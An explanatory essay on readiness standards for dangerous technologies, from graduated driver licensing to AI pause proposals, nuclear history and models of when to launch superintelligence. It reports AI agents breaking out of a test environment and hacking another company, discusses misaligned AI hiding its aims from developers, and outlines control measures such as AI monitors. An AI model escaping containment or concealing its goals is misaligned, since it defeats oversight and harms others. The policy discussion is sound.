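# Readiness standards for dangerous technologies: when to wait, and how to tell when waiting can end

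## What a readiness standard is

A readiness standard is a rule that nobody may develop or use a dangerous technology until someone has shown a specified judge that a specified condition has been met. The condition might be ten years without an accident, a solution to a technical problem, approval from outside reviewers, or the consent of the people who would bear the risk. Governments, scientists and companies have adopted or debated such rules in mining, nuclear power, aviation, genome editing and artificial intelligence. Unlike a permanent ban, a readiness standard assumes that people who cannot handle a technology safely today may be able to later, and that somebody will be able to tell when that has happened.

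### The six parts

A complete readiness standard specifies six things: what it restricts, who or what has to be ready, what the criterion is, what evidence counts, who judges whether the criterion is met, and what people may do while it is unmet. A demand such as "not until it is safe" gives a rough criterion but leaves most of the rest unspecified, so two people can both support it and mean opposite things.

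The rules for new drivers are a small, familiar example. *Graduated Driver Licensing System* (2008), a fact sheet from NHTSA, the US federal road-safety agency, describes a model scheme that answers all six questions. It restricts driving alone, at night and with teenage passengers until the learner is ready. To leave the learner's stage, a teenager must pass vision and knowledge tests, complete basic training and go at least six months without a crash or a conviction. The intermediate licence adds a road test and then twelve consecutive months without either. The state judges readiness from test results, the driving record and a parent's certificate for 30 to 50 hours of practice. In the meantime, the learner may drive only with a licensed adult of at least 21 in the car.

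That last provision matters because six clean months count as evidence only if the learner spends them driving. It also makes the results harder to interpret. NHTSA cites a national evaluation that linked the most comprehensive schemes to a fall of about 20% in 16-year-olds' involvement in fatal crashes, and it reports crash reductions of up to 60% during the restricted hours in states that limit night driving. Part of these reductions must come from teenagers driving less at dangerous times, which is a benefit of the restriction but doesn't show that anyone became ready.

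### The car, the driver and the road

Driving also shows why "who or what has to be ready" has to be answered separately. The car is the artefact, the driver is the operator, and the roads, traffic law and ambulances belong to the society that adopts the technology. Any of the three can be unready while the others are ready. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Road traffic injuries* (2026) lists failures in all three: cars without airbags or electronic stability control, drivers who speed or drink, roads without footpaths, laws that the police do not enforce, and ambulances that come minutes too late.

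Injury researchers have a standard tool for separating these, a grid devised by the epidemiologist William Haddon. The US National Academies describe it as setting the phases before, during and after a crash against human, vehicle, environmental and socioeconomic factors. The version in *A life course approach to injury prevention* lists the driver's skill under the person but the graduated licensing system under the environment. A society can therefore be unready because it lacks an institution to find out whether its operators are ready.

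The effect of the society is hard to measure, but WHO figures suggest that it is large. Low- and middle-income countries have around 60% of the world's vehicles and 92% of its road deaths, or seven or eight times as many deaths per vehicle as rich countries. *Despite notable progress, WHO says road safety remains urgent global issue*, a summary by the European Transport Safety Council, puts the risk of death in low-income countries at three times that in high-income ones, even though low-income countries have just 1% of the world's motor vehicles. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of roads and law, since the cars probably differ too, as does the share of people who travel on foot or by motorcycle. Still, a test of the car alone would miss much of the problem.

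The distinction also determines who can act on a failed test. A manufacturer can fix its brakes, but if a standard requires an ambulance service, the manufacturer has to wait for a health ministry to provide one.

### Who has to prove what

A readiness standard puts the burden of proof on the side that wants to proceed, so that side must wait if the evidence is inconclusive. Ordinary commerce mostly does the opposite. *The precautionary principle*, a summary on the European Union's law portal, EUR-Lex, notes that consumers must usually show that a product is dangerous, except in the case of medicines, pesticides and food additives.

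The usual argument for reversing the burden of proof is that, where damage may be irreversible, the party that threatens it may hold most of the facts about it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes this argument from a dissenting opinion by Judge Weeramantry in the *Nuclear Tests* proceedings between New Zealand and France. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes the same allocation for high-risk AI, with developers required to present evidence that their activities keep risks below thresholds that a regulator sets. But it may be that nobody can meet this burden. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a policy paper, advocates this rule for the most powerful AI systems but concedes that experts do not know how to show affirmative safety. Until they do, such a standard is in practice a ban.

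Several neighbouring rules look like readiness standards and differ in who must prove what, or in what happens if everybody stays at home.

| Rule | Who bears the burden of proof | If nobody does anything |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness standard | Whoever wants to proceed | The restriction stays |
| Permanent ban | Whoever wants repeal, with no agreed test to meet | The ban stays |
| Pause with an end date | Whoever wants an extension | The restriction lapses on the date |
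| Capability trigger | Whoever suspects danger, until a danger sign appears; then the developer | Work continues |
| Ordinary licensing | Each applicant, for that applicant's own case | The applicant stays out and licence-holders carry on |
| Precautionary principle | Depends on the measure | The product stays on sale until an authority acts |

A readiness standard differs from a permanent ban in that the people who set it commit in advance to what would change their minds, though the two can look identical for decades. A moratorium, which is a temporary prohibition, may end when a condition is met, when a new decision is made, or on a set date. If it ends by date alone, nobody has to demonstrate readiness. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that developers who expect no renewal can also spend the pause preparing for the day it ends.

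A capability trigger lets work continue until a danger sign appears and only then requires safeguards. Miotti objects that this makes auditors prove danger when companies should have to prove safety, and that the tests can catch only the dangers somebody thought to test for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that under one AI developer's policy, the halt begins only after a model has passed the critical threshold, so a model with that capability may exist before its safeguards do. The policy also requires the company to specify the safeguards but not to show that they are sufficient. Supporters of triggers can reasonably answer that researchers get to study the more capable systems they will eventually have to secure, and that people agree more readily to a rule that doesn't require them to stop what they are already doing. The strength of this answer depends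 on whether the danger sign reliably appears before the danger does.

Licensing is the practice most similar to a readiness standard. The two differ mainly in what is at stake in a refusal. Society has already accepted driving, so when one person fails a road test, everyone else can keep driving. But the two overlap when prior approval rules apply a readiness standard to individual products. Under the rules described in the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), the law treats drugs, pesticides and similar products as hazardous until the business has done the scientific work to show otherwise.

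The precautionary principle is looser than any of these. The Rio Declaration, which the Commission quotes, states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This permits an authority to act without specifying what it should do or when it should stop. EPRS (2015), the European Parliament's research service, reports that no definition is universally accepted and that most experts do not think the principle calls for bans or a reversed burden of proof. The Commission would decide case by case whether to reverse the burden. Unlike many proposals for readiness standards, the Commission places a duty on those who impose restrictions. Their measures are provisional and last as long as the science stays inconclusive and the risk too high to impose on society, and research must continue in the meantime. World trade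 rules on food and plant safety likewise require a country that restricts a product on thin evidence to seek better evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time.

### Three designs

Standards also differ in the form of the criterion.

A duration-based test is met when a set period passes, usually without a specified failure. Unlike a pause with an end date, the period starts again if that failure occurs. The test is easy to check if accidents are recorded honestly. But as Finke notes of treaties that would wait for a period without AI incidents, a clean record under restrictions may be weak evidence of what would happen without them. Someone who wants the restrictions to last could also stage an incident.

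Developers pass a listed-condition test when they have shown that they meet every condition on a list fixed in advance. Finke imagines a list of open research problems modelled on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. With such a list, developers know what to work on, but they may satisfy the wording of an item without achieving its purpose. The list also leaves out any condition its writers didn't think of.

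In a holistic test, a judge weighs all the evidence and decides whether it justifies proceeding. The evidence may be presented as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Cases* (2024) reports that six industries in the UK use safety cases, and explains how separate arguments about an AI system might combine into one case. The judge can consider facts that nobody foresaw, but two competent judges may disagree, and the applicant cannot know beforehand what will be enough.

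Finke grades possible treaty conditions on accuracy (how well they track the real risk) and verifiability (how clearly everyone can see that the parties have met them). A fixed time limit rates low on accuracy and high on verifiability. An absence of incidents rates medium on accuracy and high on verifiability. Progress in preparedness, judged by experts or measured against specified problems, rates high on accuracy and medium on verifiability. These are one author's qualitative judgements, but the pattern is plausible because the things that matter most about safety are seldom the easiest to check.

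An invented case shows how much the designs can differ. A company makes a mineral block that stores enough heat to warm a house for a winter. If the block cracks, it can release all of that heat within seconds. Two thousand houses in a mild coastal town have used the blocks for five years, and no block has burst. The casing and the safety vent have passed laboratory tests. A third of the country's fire services have trained to respond to a burst.

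If the standard is five years without a burst, the company may sell to everyone tomorrow. If the standard is a list of requirements (a casing, a vent, and training in every fire district), the company must wait for the training, which it does not control. A review panel might instead allow the blocks in 20,000 houses in mild districts with trained fire crews and refuse the rest. Zero bursts in the trial's 10,000 house-years are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about three bursts per 10,000 houses a year, or about 300 a year in a million homes. The blocks have also never been through a hard frost.

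If the facts were the same except that a lorry hit a house in the fourth year and the house's block burst, the clock would restart. The duration-based test, which had been met, would then not be met for another four years. The list would give the same result as before. The panel would want to know how bad the burst was, and might even be reassured.

### Two errors

Any standard can fail by letting people proceed too early or by making them wait too long. Statisticians who study drug approval call approving a bad drug a Type I error and rejecting a good one a Type II error.

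Lowering one error usually raises the other because the evidence for safe and unsafe technologies overlaps. *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners* explains the standard model using doctors' decisions about which patients to refer for suspected cancer. Patients who need referral score higher on average than those who do not, but some scores could come from either group. A doctor who requires a higher score before referring makes fewer needless referrals but misses more of the patients who need one.

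The same model fits technologies. Suppose each has a safety score, and safe technologies score on average two standard deviations above unsafe ones. If there are as many safe technologies as unsafe ones, and proceeding with an unsafe one is *R* times as bad as holding back a safe one, the pass mark that minimizes expected loss is *d*/2 + (ln *R*)/*d* standard deviations above the unsafe average, where *d* is the gap between the two averages in standard deviations (here, 2).

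| How much worse it is to proceed too early | Best pass mark | Unsafe technologies that pass | Safe technologies held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 10 times worse | 2.2 | 1.6% | 56% |
| 100 times worse | 3.3 | 0.05% | 90% |

The bottom row shows the case where an early mistake would be catastrophic and the evidence is only fairly good. The best available standard then refuses nine out of ten safe technologies, so a refusal is weak evidence that a technology is dangerous.

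The best threshold depends heavily on *R*, and waiting also harms people. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) chose the threshold for drug trials by minimising expected harm in this way, and found that the best threshold depends on how deadly the untreated disease is. Real decision-makers may not weigh the harms so evenly. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2014) argue that the FDA, the US drug regulator, puts far too much emphasis on errors of commission over errors of omission, and that its wish to avoid blame makes this worse. Companies with money at stake push for less waiting.

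Better evidence can reduce both errors at once. If the gap in the example widens from two standard deviations to three and *R* stays at 10, the best pass mark lets through 1.2% of unsafe technologies and holds back 23% of safe ones, down from 56%. But better evidence often comes from supervised use, which a rule against all use would also forbid. Under the European approval rules that the Commission describes, the legislator may not authorise the use of a substance while its risk remains uncertain, except for tests in exceptional cases.

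## The argument that humanity is not ready

People who ask for a readiness standard usually start from the claim that humanity is not ready for the technology. They can mean that humanity lacks the knowledge, because nobody knows how to make the technology safe. They can mean that it lacks the institutions, because engineers know a safe method but nobody can make everyone follow it. Or they can mean that it lacks the wisdom, because people would do something terrible with the technology even if it worked as its makers intended.

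People who say humanity is not ready may mean that it lacks knowledge, a treaty or wisdom, and each calls for a different standard of readiness. Researchers can supply the knowledge and publish the evidence, but only governments can supply a treaty, and it isn't clear that anyone can supply wisdom.

### Knowledge, institutions and wisdom

*We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky 2023) argues that humanity lacks the knowledge to handle advanced AI safely. Holden Karnofsky, who then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is usually optimistic about technology but makes exceptions for AI and for biology that could lead to advanced bioweapons. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with those of its makers) at somewhere between 10% and 90% if developers built sufficiently advanced systems soon and on roughly the current path. He wrote that companies could not yet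 protect their models from thieves and that fixing this might take years. Researchers also did not know how to align advanced systems, and he could not say when they would make the breakthroughs they needed, since even decades might not be enough. He disclosed that he was married to the president of the AI company Anthropic and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI.

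The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, reasons in the same way. Its *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes halting AI development until it can proceed safely. MIRI thinks the halt could last decades, because the field is immature and researchers understand little of what happens inside large neural networks.

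The best-known statement about institutions is "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay by Sun Microsystems co-founder Bill Joy in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large industrial sites, which governments can watch. Joy expected genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics to require mostly knowledge, and some of their products to be able to copy themselves. He thought controls designed for states would then fail against individuals, so he recommended giving up the most dangerous lines of research. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) warns of a "recipe for ruin", a simple set of instructions that an ordinary person could follow cheaply to do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today, but Nielsen thinks people will probably find one if current institutions continue.

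Discussions of wisdom usually start with the astronomer Carl Sagan, who argued in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) that humanity's power had grown faster than its wisdom. In a 1978 passage that Nielsen quotes, Sagan considered whether every technical civilisation destroys itself, which would explain why no aliens have appeared, but he thought such despair premature. The philosopher Toby Ord builds *The Precipice* (2020) on the same gap between power and wisdom, and puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following century at about one in six. Ord wants to keep technological progress, but he wants humanity to bring the risk down to a low and stable level, then think for a long time about what it wants, and only then make changes it cannot undo.

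The most quoted image comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). In a passage reproduced in the forum post *Urgent*, he compares people facing an intelligence explosion (AI that rapidly improves itself) to small children playing with a bomb. The children don't understand the bomb, and they might not behave sensibly even if they did. Nielsen separates these two problems. He points out that even if alignment were completely solved, a perfectly obedient superintelligence could do enormous damage if it took orders from a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to acquire weapons to kill nearly all humans.

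In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, recalls a scene in the film of Sagan's novel *Contact* in which an astronomer says she would ask aliens how they survived their technological adolescence. He finds it "deeply unclear" whether humanity's social, political and technological systems are mature enough for the power that AI is about to bring. He also calls stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, untenable. Someone can therefore believe that humanity is unready and still reject a readiness standard.

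### From "not ready" to "wait"

To get from unreadiness to a rule that people must wait, one needs five premises:

1. Failure could be irreversible.
2. We now lack something that we need in order to avoid it.
3. We can gain that thing without first having the technology.
4. Waiting is possible and costs less than it saves.
5. We could recognise that we had gained it.

Amodei accepts the first two claims and rejects the fourth. Someone who rejects the third would go ahead carefully and learn along the way. Someone who accepts all of them except the fifth would find a readiness standard useless and would have to choose between a permanent ban and going ahead despite the risk.

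The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a detailed attempt to show what acting on the whole argument would involve. In its scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its six authors, told Axios that delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems that superintelligence brings (*New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*). According to an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), the group gives this plan or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening, and he puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does.

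The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, sets out its stages in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down an estimated 98.5% of existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. Companies train more capable systems under a ceiling, which both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s everyone pauses at systems about as good as the best human experts and uses them to work on alignment. They go further only when they are very certain that the work has succeeded. The scenario puts this in 2040, but that date is a guess, and the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment is still unsolved then.

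### Errors that leave nobody to learn from them

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the classic case against this kind of caution in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He objected to what he called "trial without error", a rule that nobody may try anything until they have shown it will do no harm. He argued that people are bad at predicting harm and mostly discover what is safe by trying things, noticing what goes wrong and correcting it. A society that forbids a trial also loses what it would have learned from it, including ways to reduce dangers it already faces. The mathematician John von Neumann held a similar view in the 1955 essay that Nielsen quotes. He expected safety to come from a long sequence of small, correct decisions and thought it unreasonable to ask for a complete recipe in advance.

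The usual reply is that trial and error works only if people survive the errors. Suppose each trial of some technology carries a 1% chance of a disaster that nobody recovers from. A society that runs 100 trials has a 37% chance of getting through them all. Lessons from the harmless trials improve those odds only if they reduce the risk of later trials.

*A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), applies this reply to AI. Developers can safely test a system only while it is too weak to kill everyone, but its alignment has to hold once it is strong enough to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to testing whether a colleague, Bob, would make a good dictator by letting him play dictator of a small town. Bob knows the townspeople can still beat him up and refuse him the job, so his good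 behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

Defenders of trial and error can answer that smaller failures will probably come first. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Kokotajlo regards the incident as a real case of lost control, but it was also a survivable error that engineers can study. He worries that a capable, misaligned system might understand its situation and hide its aims until it no longer needed to. Developers could then fix every failure they saw without discovering the misalignment.

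Others doubt that the stakes are so high. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, rejects the idea that superintelligence implies near-omnipotence. If Lee is right, errors with AI will stay survivable and Wildavsky's objection applies in full. Nielsen explains that this dispute is hard to settle because the most worrying routes to disaster are the ones nobody can describe. If people today can describe a route in detail, finding it didn't take a superhuman intelligence. He agrees that it is still reasonable to demand a detailed argument.

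The premise requires only that irreversible failure is a serious possibility. Amodei denies that misaligned AI is inevitable, or even probable from first principles, but still considers it a real existential risk. For most technologies, however, the premise is false. When a bad car design kills people, the manufacturer recalls it and the next design is better. Wildavsky's argument is a good reason to limit readiness standards to cases where someone has given specific reasons to think a single failure could prevent further learning.

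### Who "we" are

The claim that "we" lack something treats humanity as one agent, which it isn't. One laboratory may guard its models well while another leaves them exposed. People also have different stakes. A patient with an incurable disease has more reason to accept a risky technology that might produce a cure than a healthy 20-year-old does.

Bostrom compares humanity to children playing with a bomb. Each child has a separate trigger, and he expects that one of them will press it. If twenty developers each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe to go ahead, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will.

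So the premise holds in a changed form. Where one actor's mistake could harm everyone for good, humanity is only as ready as the least careful actor who can get the technology. This makes unreadiness easier to show but harder to fix. It also makes much of the missing knowledge an institutional problem, because a laboratory that solves alignment still has to get the others to use the solution. The AI Futures Project therefore gives much of its attention to chips and inspectors. Alexander describes the aim as a deal that would benefit each country even if it expected the other to cheat as much as it could.

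Karnofsky feared that a badly enforced pause could be worse than none, because it would take the people most worried about the risks out of AI development while the least worried raced ahead. He thought that a US law against larger training runs would probably be good if it stayed in place until there was a convincing scientific way to bound the risks, but that a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was spotty and the next party in power was likely to overturn it.

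### Learning to handle something nobody has

People learn to drive by driving. If societies can likewise become ready for dangerous technologies only by using them, then a society that forbids their use until it is ready will never become ready.

By 2023 Karnofsky favoured a pause, though he had not a few years earlier. He changed his mind partly because researchers could now learn a huge amount by studying existing models, and partly because he could no longer rule out that a modest increase in scale would make them catastrophically dangerous. On this view, a pause can come too early as well as too late, since researchers with nothing useful to study will learn little from the wait. He notes that some people go further and see continued scaling as an important source of progress on safety, because much alignment research works better with more advanced systems.

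Kokotajlo partly agrees with them. He thinks human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade to solve alignment. He finds it plausible that a billion honest AI researchers of human ability, thinking at a hundred times human speed, would solve it in a few years. His plan therefore depends on a weaker version of the premise, that people can gain what they need without building superintelligence but would have to build AI far more capable than today's.

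The AI systems doing the research would then have to be safe to use before anyone has solved alignment. The plan relies on control, meaning arrangements that keep a system from doing harm even if it tries to. The systems would run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor them and report anything suspicious to people, while other teams constantly tried to break the security. Alexander concedes that none of this would hold a superintelligence. Soares, in comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, expects that people working on alignment with AI help would converge on wrong answers and push ahead anyway. He prefers a complete shutdown. The plan is sympathetic to that view but argues that such an agreement would be unstable and hard to get support for.

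Institutions are easier to prepare in advance. Alexander reports that equipment to monitor data centres could be ready in one or two years, and inspectors could practise with it on ordinary chips. Societies can also build some defences before the danger arrives. In Nielsen's example, whether long-range missiles threaten everyone depends partly on whether an effective missile shield came first.

Wisdom is the hardest to gain this way. People who have never held a power cannot show how they would use it, and a rehearsal with less power has the same weakness as Bob's town.

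### What waiting costs

The case for waiting also requires that waiting be possible, and in January 2026 Amodei argued that it was not. He said the formula for powerful AI is simple, so if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast, and authoritarian states would carry on if the democracies stopped. He thought development could be slowed only slightly. In his view, export controls on chips would slow authoritarian states by a few years, and the democracies could use part of that lead to build AI more carefully.

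Even if everyone waited, people would go without the technology's benefits in the meantime and would still face other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Alexander adds that a delay gets harder to maintain as it goes on. Treaties collapse, and a country that had hidden 1.5% of its chips could train a dangerous system on them after somewhat more than a decade. Chips and algorithms also improve until a university laboratory can do what now takes a city-sized data centre. He concludes that the right delay is decades, not centuries.

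### Recognising readiness

Few, if any, societies seem to have felt ready for a major technology before adopting it. For example, cars had been on the roads for years before most places tested drivers. Critics can reasonably object that if people wait until they feel ready, they will never proceed, and the readiness standard will become a ban.

This is a good objection to asking people how they feel, but a standard can be more specific. Karnofsky would end a pause when it was clear how to advance *some amount further* with negligible catastrophic risk, and start a new pause before the risk rose above that level. A judge would only ever have to declare humanity ready for the next small step, not for superintelligence. He thought the sequence of steps and pauses might last decades or more. It would also require a science of AI strong enough to detect early signs of any danger that people had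 no protection against.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a judge could do even this. They imagine aliens who offer humanity great wealth if it makes a delivery to another star, and destruction if it fails. Scientists have just discovered Newton's laws of motion, which have passed every practical test, and ask for permission to launch. The laws break down at the speeds required, but the only hints of this are small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. A regulator would have to refuse permission on that evidence, despite the laws' many successful predictions. Yudkowsky and Soares think a realistic regulator probably couldn't tell that the answer should be no, which is part of why they want humanity to back away from superintelligence entirely.

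The scientists in this story jump from speeds they have tested to speeds far beyond them, and Karnofsky's small steps are meant to avoid such a jump. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with him about whether every step can be small. They think one cannot, because at some point a system goes from having no real chance of taking over to having one.

Judging wisdom is harder still. A learner driver has an examiner who can already drive, and the state has records of millions of earlier drivers. Humanity has no such examiner, and Bostrom remarks that there is no grown-up in sight. It also has no records of other civilisations. The word "adolescence" obscures this difficulty, because nearly all teenagers grow up and nobody knows whether civilisations do. The question in *Contact* is in effect a request for the missing records. If humanity is unwise, so are the people who would certify that it had become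 wise. This applies both to expert panels and to the public consent that the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence asks for. In practice, anyone writing a standard has to substitute something observable for wisdom, such as whether treaties have been kept or weapons left unused.

### The atomic bomb

Nuclear weapons are a hard test of the argument because humanity went ahead with them in 1945 and has had 81 years to find out whether it was ready.

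Lack of technical knowledge was the smallest problem with the atomic bomb. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build it, had worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, but they calculated that it would not. The first test succeeded in July 1945, and the bombs that the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki the following month worked as intended, killing well over 100,000 people. Scientists still had much to learn about fallout and the long-term effects of radiation, but knowing more about how to make the bomb work safely would not have saved the two cities.

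No international body could control the atomic bomb. The United States proposed one in the Baruch Plan of 1946, but the plan failed at the United Nations. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

The evidence on wisdom is mixed. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, later said in testimony that *Urgent* also quotes that people who see something "technically sweet" go ahead and argue about what to do with it afterwards. The project had begun out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany would not, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. In June 1945, however, a group of scientists in Chicago led by James Franck warned of an arms race and urged the government to demonstrate the bomb on an uninhabited place before using it on a city. Some of those involved had the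 foresight needed, but no institution gave their judgement enough weight.

Whether the world has become ready since depends on the test.

| Possible standard | When the world would have met it |
|---|---|
| Ten years without use in war | August 1955, seven years before the Cuban missile crisis |
| Fifty years without use in war | August 1995 |
| Treaty limits, with inspections, on the American and Russian long-range arsenals | From 1994, with one gap, until inspections stopped in March 2020 |
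| International control of all material for bombs | Never |

The world would have passed the ten-year test just before its most dangerous nuclear confrontation. It still would not have passed the test of international control, so nuclear weapons would remain forbidden. Some people would consider that the right outcome. Others believe that fear of nuclear weapons has prevented a third world war, though this can't be tested.

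The history also supports the view that readiness comes from use. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their leaders in 1963 because the Cuban crisis had shown how slowly they communicated. It is hard to imagine them building it for a weapon that neither side had. But they learned this from an error that they survived, possibly by luck. If the crisis had ended in nuclear war, few historians might be left to cite it as evidence against this view.

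A society can also meet a condition and later stop meeting it. Inspections under New START, the last treaty to limit the American and Russian long-range arsenals, stopped in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. Kokotajlo and his co-authors try to prepare for such a breakdown by having countries build new data centres where the rival power could destroy them if the deal failed, so that a renewed race would start from roughly where the old one had stopped. This would not have been possible with the bomb, because physicists in other countries could work out how to build one themselves.

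## How long it pays to wait

The argument for a readiness standard assumes that waiting does more good than harm. That depends on how dangerous the technology is now, how fast people are making it safer, and what dangers they face without it. Once someone has put numbers on these, they can work out the best length of wait with simple arithmetic.

### The basic timing rule

In 2021 Binder published a minimal model of when to launch superintelligence. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes it as a trade-off between the risk that builds up while people wait and the one-off risk of the launch. Other technologies involve the same trade-off. For example, a project to cool the planet could permanently end the danger from climate change or cause a disaster of its own.

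Suppose that people who go without the technology face a background risk of *m* a year. A launch would end in catastrophe with probability *p*, and safety work makes *p* fall at a rate of *s* a year. If people wait *t* years and then launch, their chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is

exp(−*mt*) × (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the risk on the launch date. If they wait slightly longer, other dangers reduce this chance in proportion to *m*(1 − *p*), while safety progress increases it in proportion to *sp*. Waiting pays as long as *sp* is the larger of the two. They are equal when

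*p* = *m*/(*m* + *s*)

This is the launch threshold. People should wait until the risk is at or below it, then launch. The length of the wait is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the starting risk to the threshold, divided by *s*.

The table below assumes a starting risk of 50% and a background risk of 1/40 a year, which is the yearly chance of death for someone with an average of 40 years left to live.

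| Rate of safety progress (*s*) | Fall in launch risk each year | Launch threshold | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 1.2% | 1.9 years |
| 0.2 | 18% | 11% | 7.5 years |
| 0.02 | 2% | 56% | None |

In the middle row, the wait raises a person's chance of living to see a safe launch from 50% to 74%, even though 17% of the people alive at the start die before the launch.

The worthwhile wait is short if safety progress is fast, because the risk soon becomes small, and also if progress is slow, because more people would die of other causes during the wait than a safer launch would save. On these assumptions, the wait is longest, at about nine years, if the risk falls by about 8% a year.

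The bottom row is disturbing because its rule is to launch at once despite a 50% chance of catastrophe. This happens partly because the formula gives no value to life before the launch, an assumption that fits most technologies poorly. It treats someone who lives another 40 happy years without the technology as no better off than someone whom the launch kills on the first day.

### Whose losses count

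A background risk of 1/40 includes the ordinary deaths of people alive today. Someone who cares only about the survival of humanity would count only disasters that could end the species. If such disasters have a probability of 0.001 a year and *s* is still 0.2, the launch threshold falls from 11% to 0.5%, and the best wait grows from 7.5 years to 23.

Bostrom calls a view *person-affecting* if it considers only the interests of existing people, and *impersonal* if it also considers everyone who might live in the future. In earlier work, from 2003, he took the impersonal view and found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

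The figure of 0.001 is a guess, but an old survey implies a similar one. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, published a model of the same trade-off that counted only extinction. It used a survey from a conference at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group in Oxford, in which the median answer put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%. Advanced AI accounted for five percentage points of this. Spreading the other 14 points over the model's period of 2015 to 2100 gives a background risk of about 0.0018 a year and a best wait of about 20 years. Few of these risks have a track record to check the answers against, so the survey shows little more than what some interested people believed.

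According to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk*, delaying superintelligence tends to reduce the total risk to humanity if the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks, and to increase it otherwise. This comparison leaves out how fast the risk from AI falls, which the timing rule takes into account. Under that rule, a 50% risk that never falls gives no reason to wait, while a 2% risk that halves every year justifies waiting nearly four years if the background risk is 0.1% a year.

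People who hold one view would therefore choose a different date from people who hold the other. The next table shows what each group loses if the other group chooses the date, again with a starting risk of 50% and *s* at 0.2.

| Launch after | Risk at launch | Chance that a person alive today sees a safe launch | Chance that humanity does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 years | 11% | 74% | 88% |
| 15.5 years | 2.3% | 66% | 96% |
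| 23 years | 0.5% | 56% | 97% |

The middle row shows the latest date at which existing people keep at least nine-tenths of their best chance. Waiting until then gives humanity most of the benefit of the long wait, while people alive today lose less than half as much as they would under the long wait. In this example, a fairly small concession settles most of the dispute between the two views.

Existing people would also disagree among themselves. If *s* is 0.2, someone with an average of ten years left would do best with a wait of two years and a launch at 33% risk. Someone with 60 years left would prefer to wait more than nine years, until the risk was below 8%. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and argues that policymakers who give extra weight to the worst off should favour an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. He adds that an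 old person may want a later launch for a grandchild's sake, and a young person an earlier one for a parent's. He expects these wishes to roughly cancel out.

Binder drew a more worrying conclusion about governments. A government that feared a nuclear attack might put its own background risk at 1% a year, and it could then rationally launch the technology at a risk of nearly 5%, about ten times the threshold for humanity. A new safety technique could even make humanity less safe if it reduced the risk just enough to persuade such a government to go ahead.

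### The patient and the operation

Bostrom's paper applies this kind of reasoning in the most detail. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, whereas other writers had compared it to Russian roulette. The patient may die on the operating table, but the disease will kill them if they do nothing. They might wait for a better surgeon, but they could die in the meantime. Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day, so life without superintelligence is not a safe alternative.

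In his simplest model, people must launch superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, they have an average of 40 years left, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, medicine gives everyone the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, for as long as they live. Their average remaining life is then about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

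(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. The model also assumes that everyone receives the treatment and that nobody can develop it any other way.

Another problem with adding up life-years is that it can favour a launch that kills most of the population. Bostrom notes that *x* can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. If a launch were certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each, the average would be 42 years, two more than without the launch, so the model would favour it. Most people would call this mass murder, which suggests that a higher average life expectancy is not enough to justify a launch.

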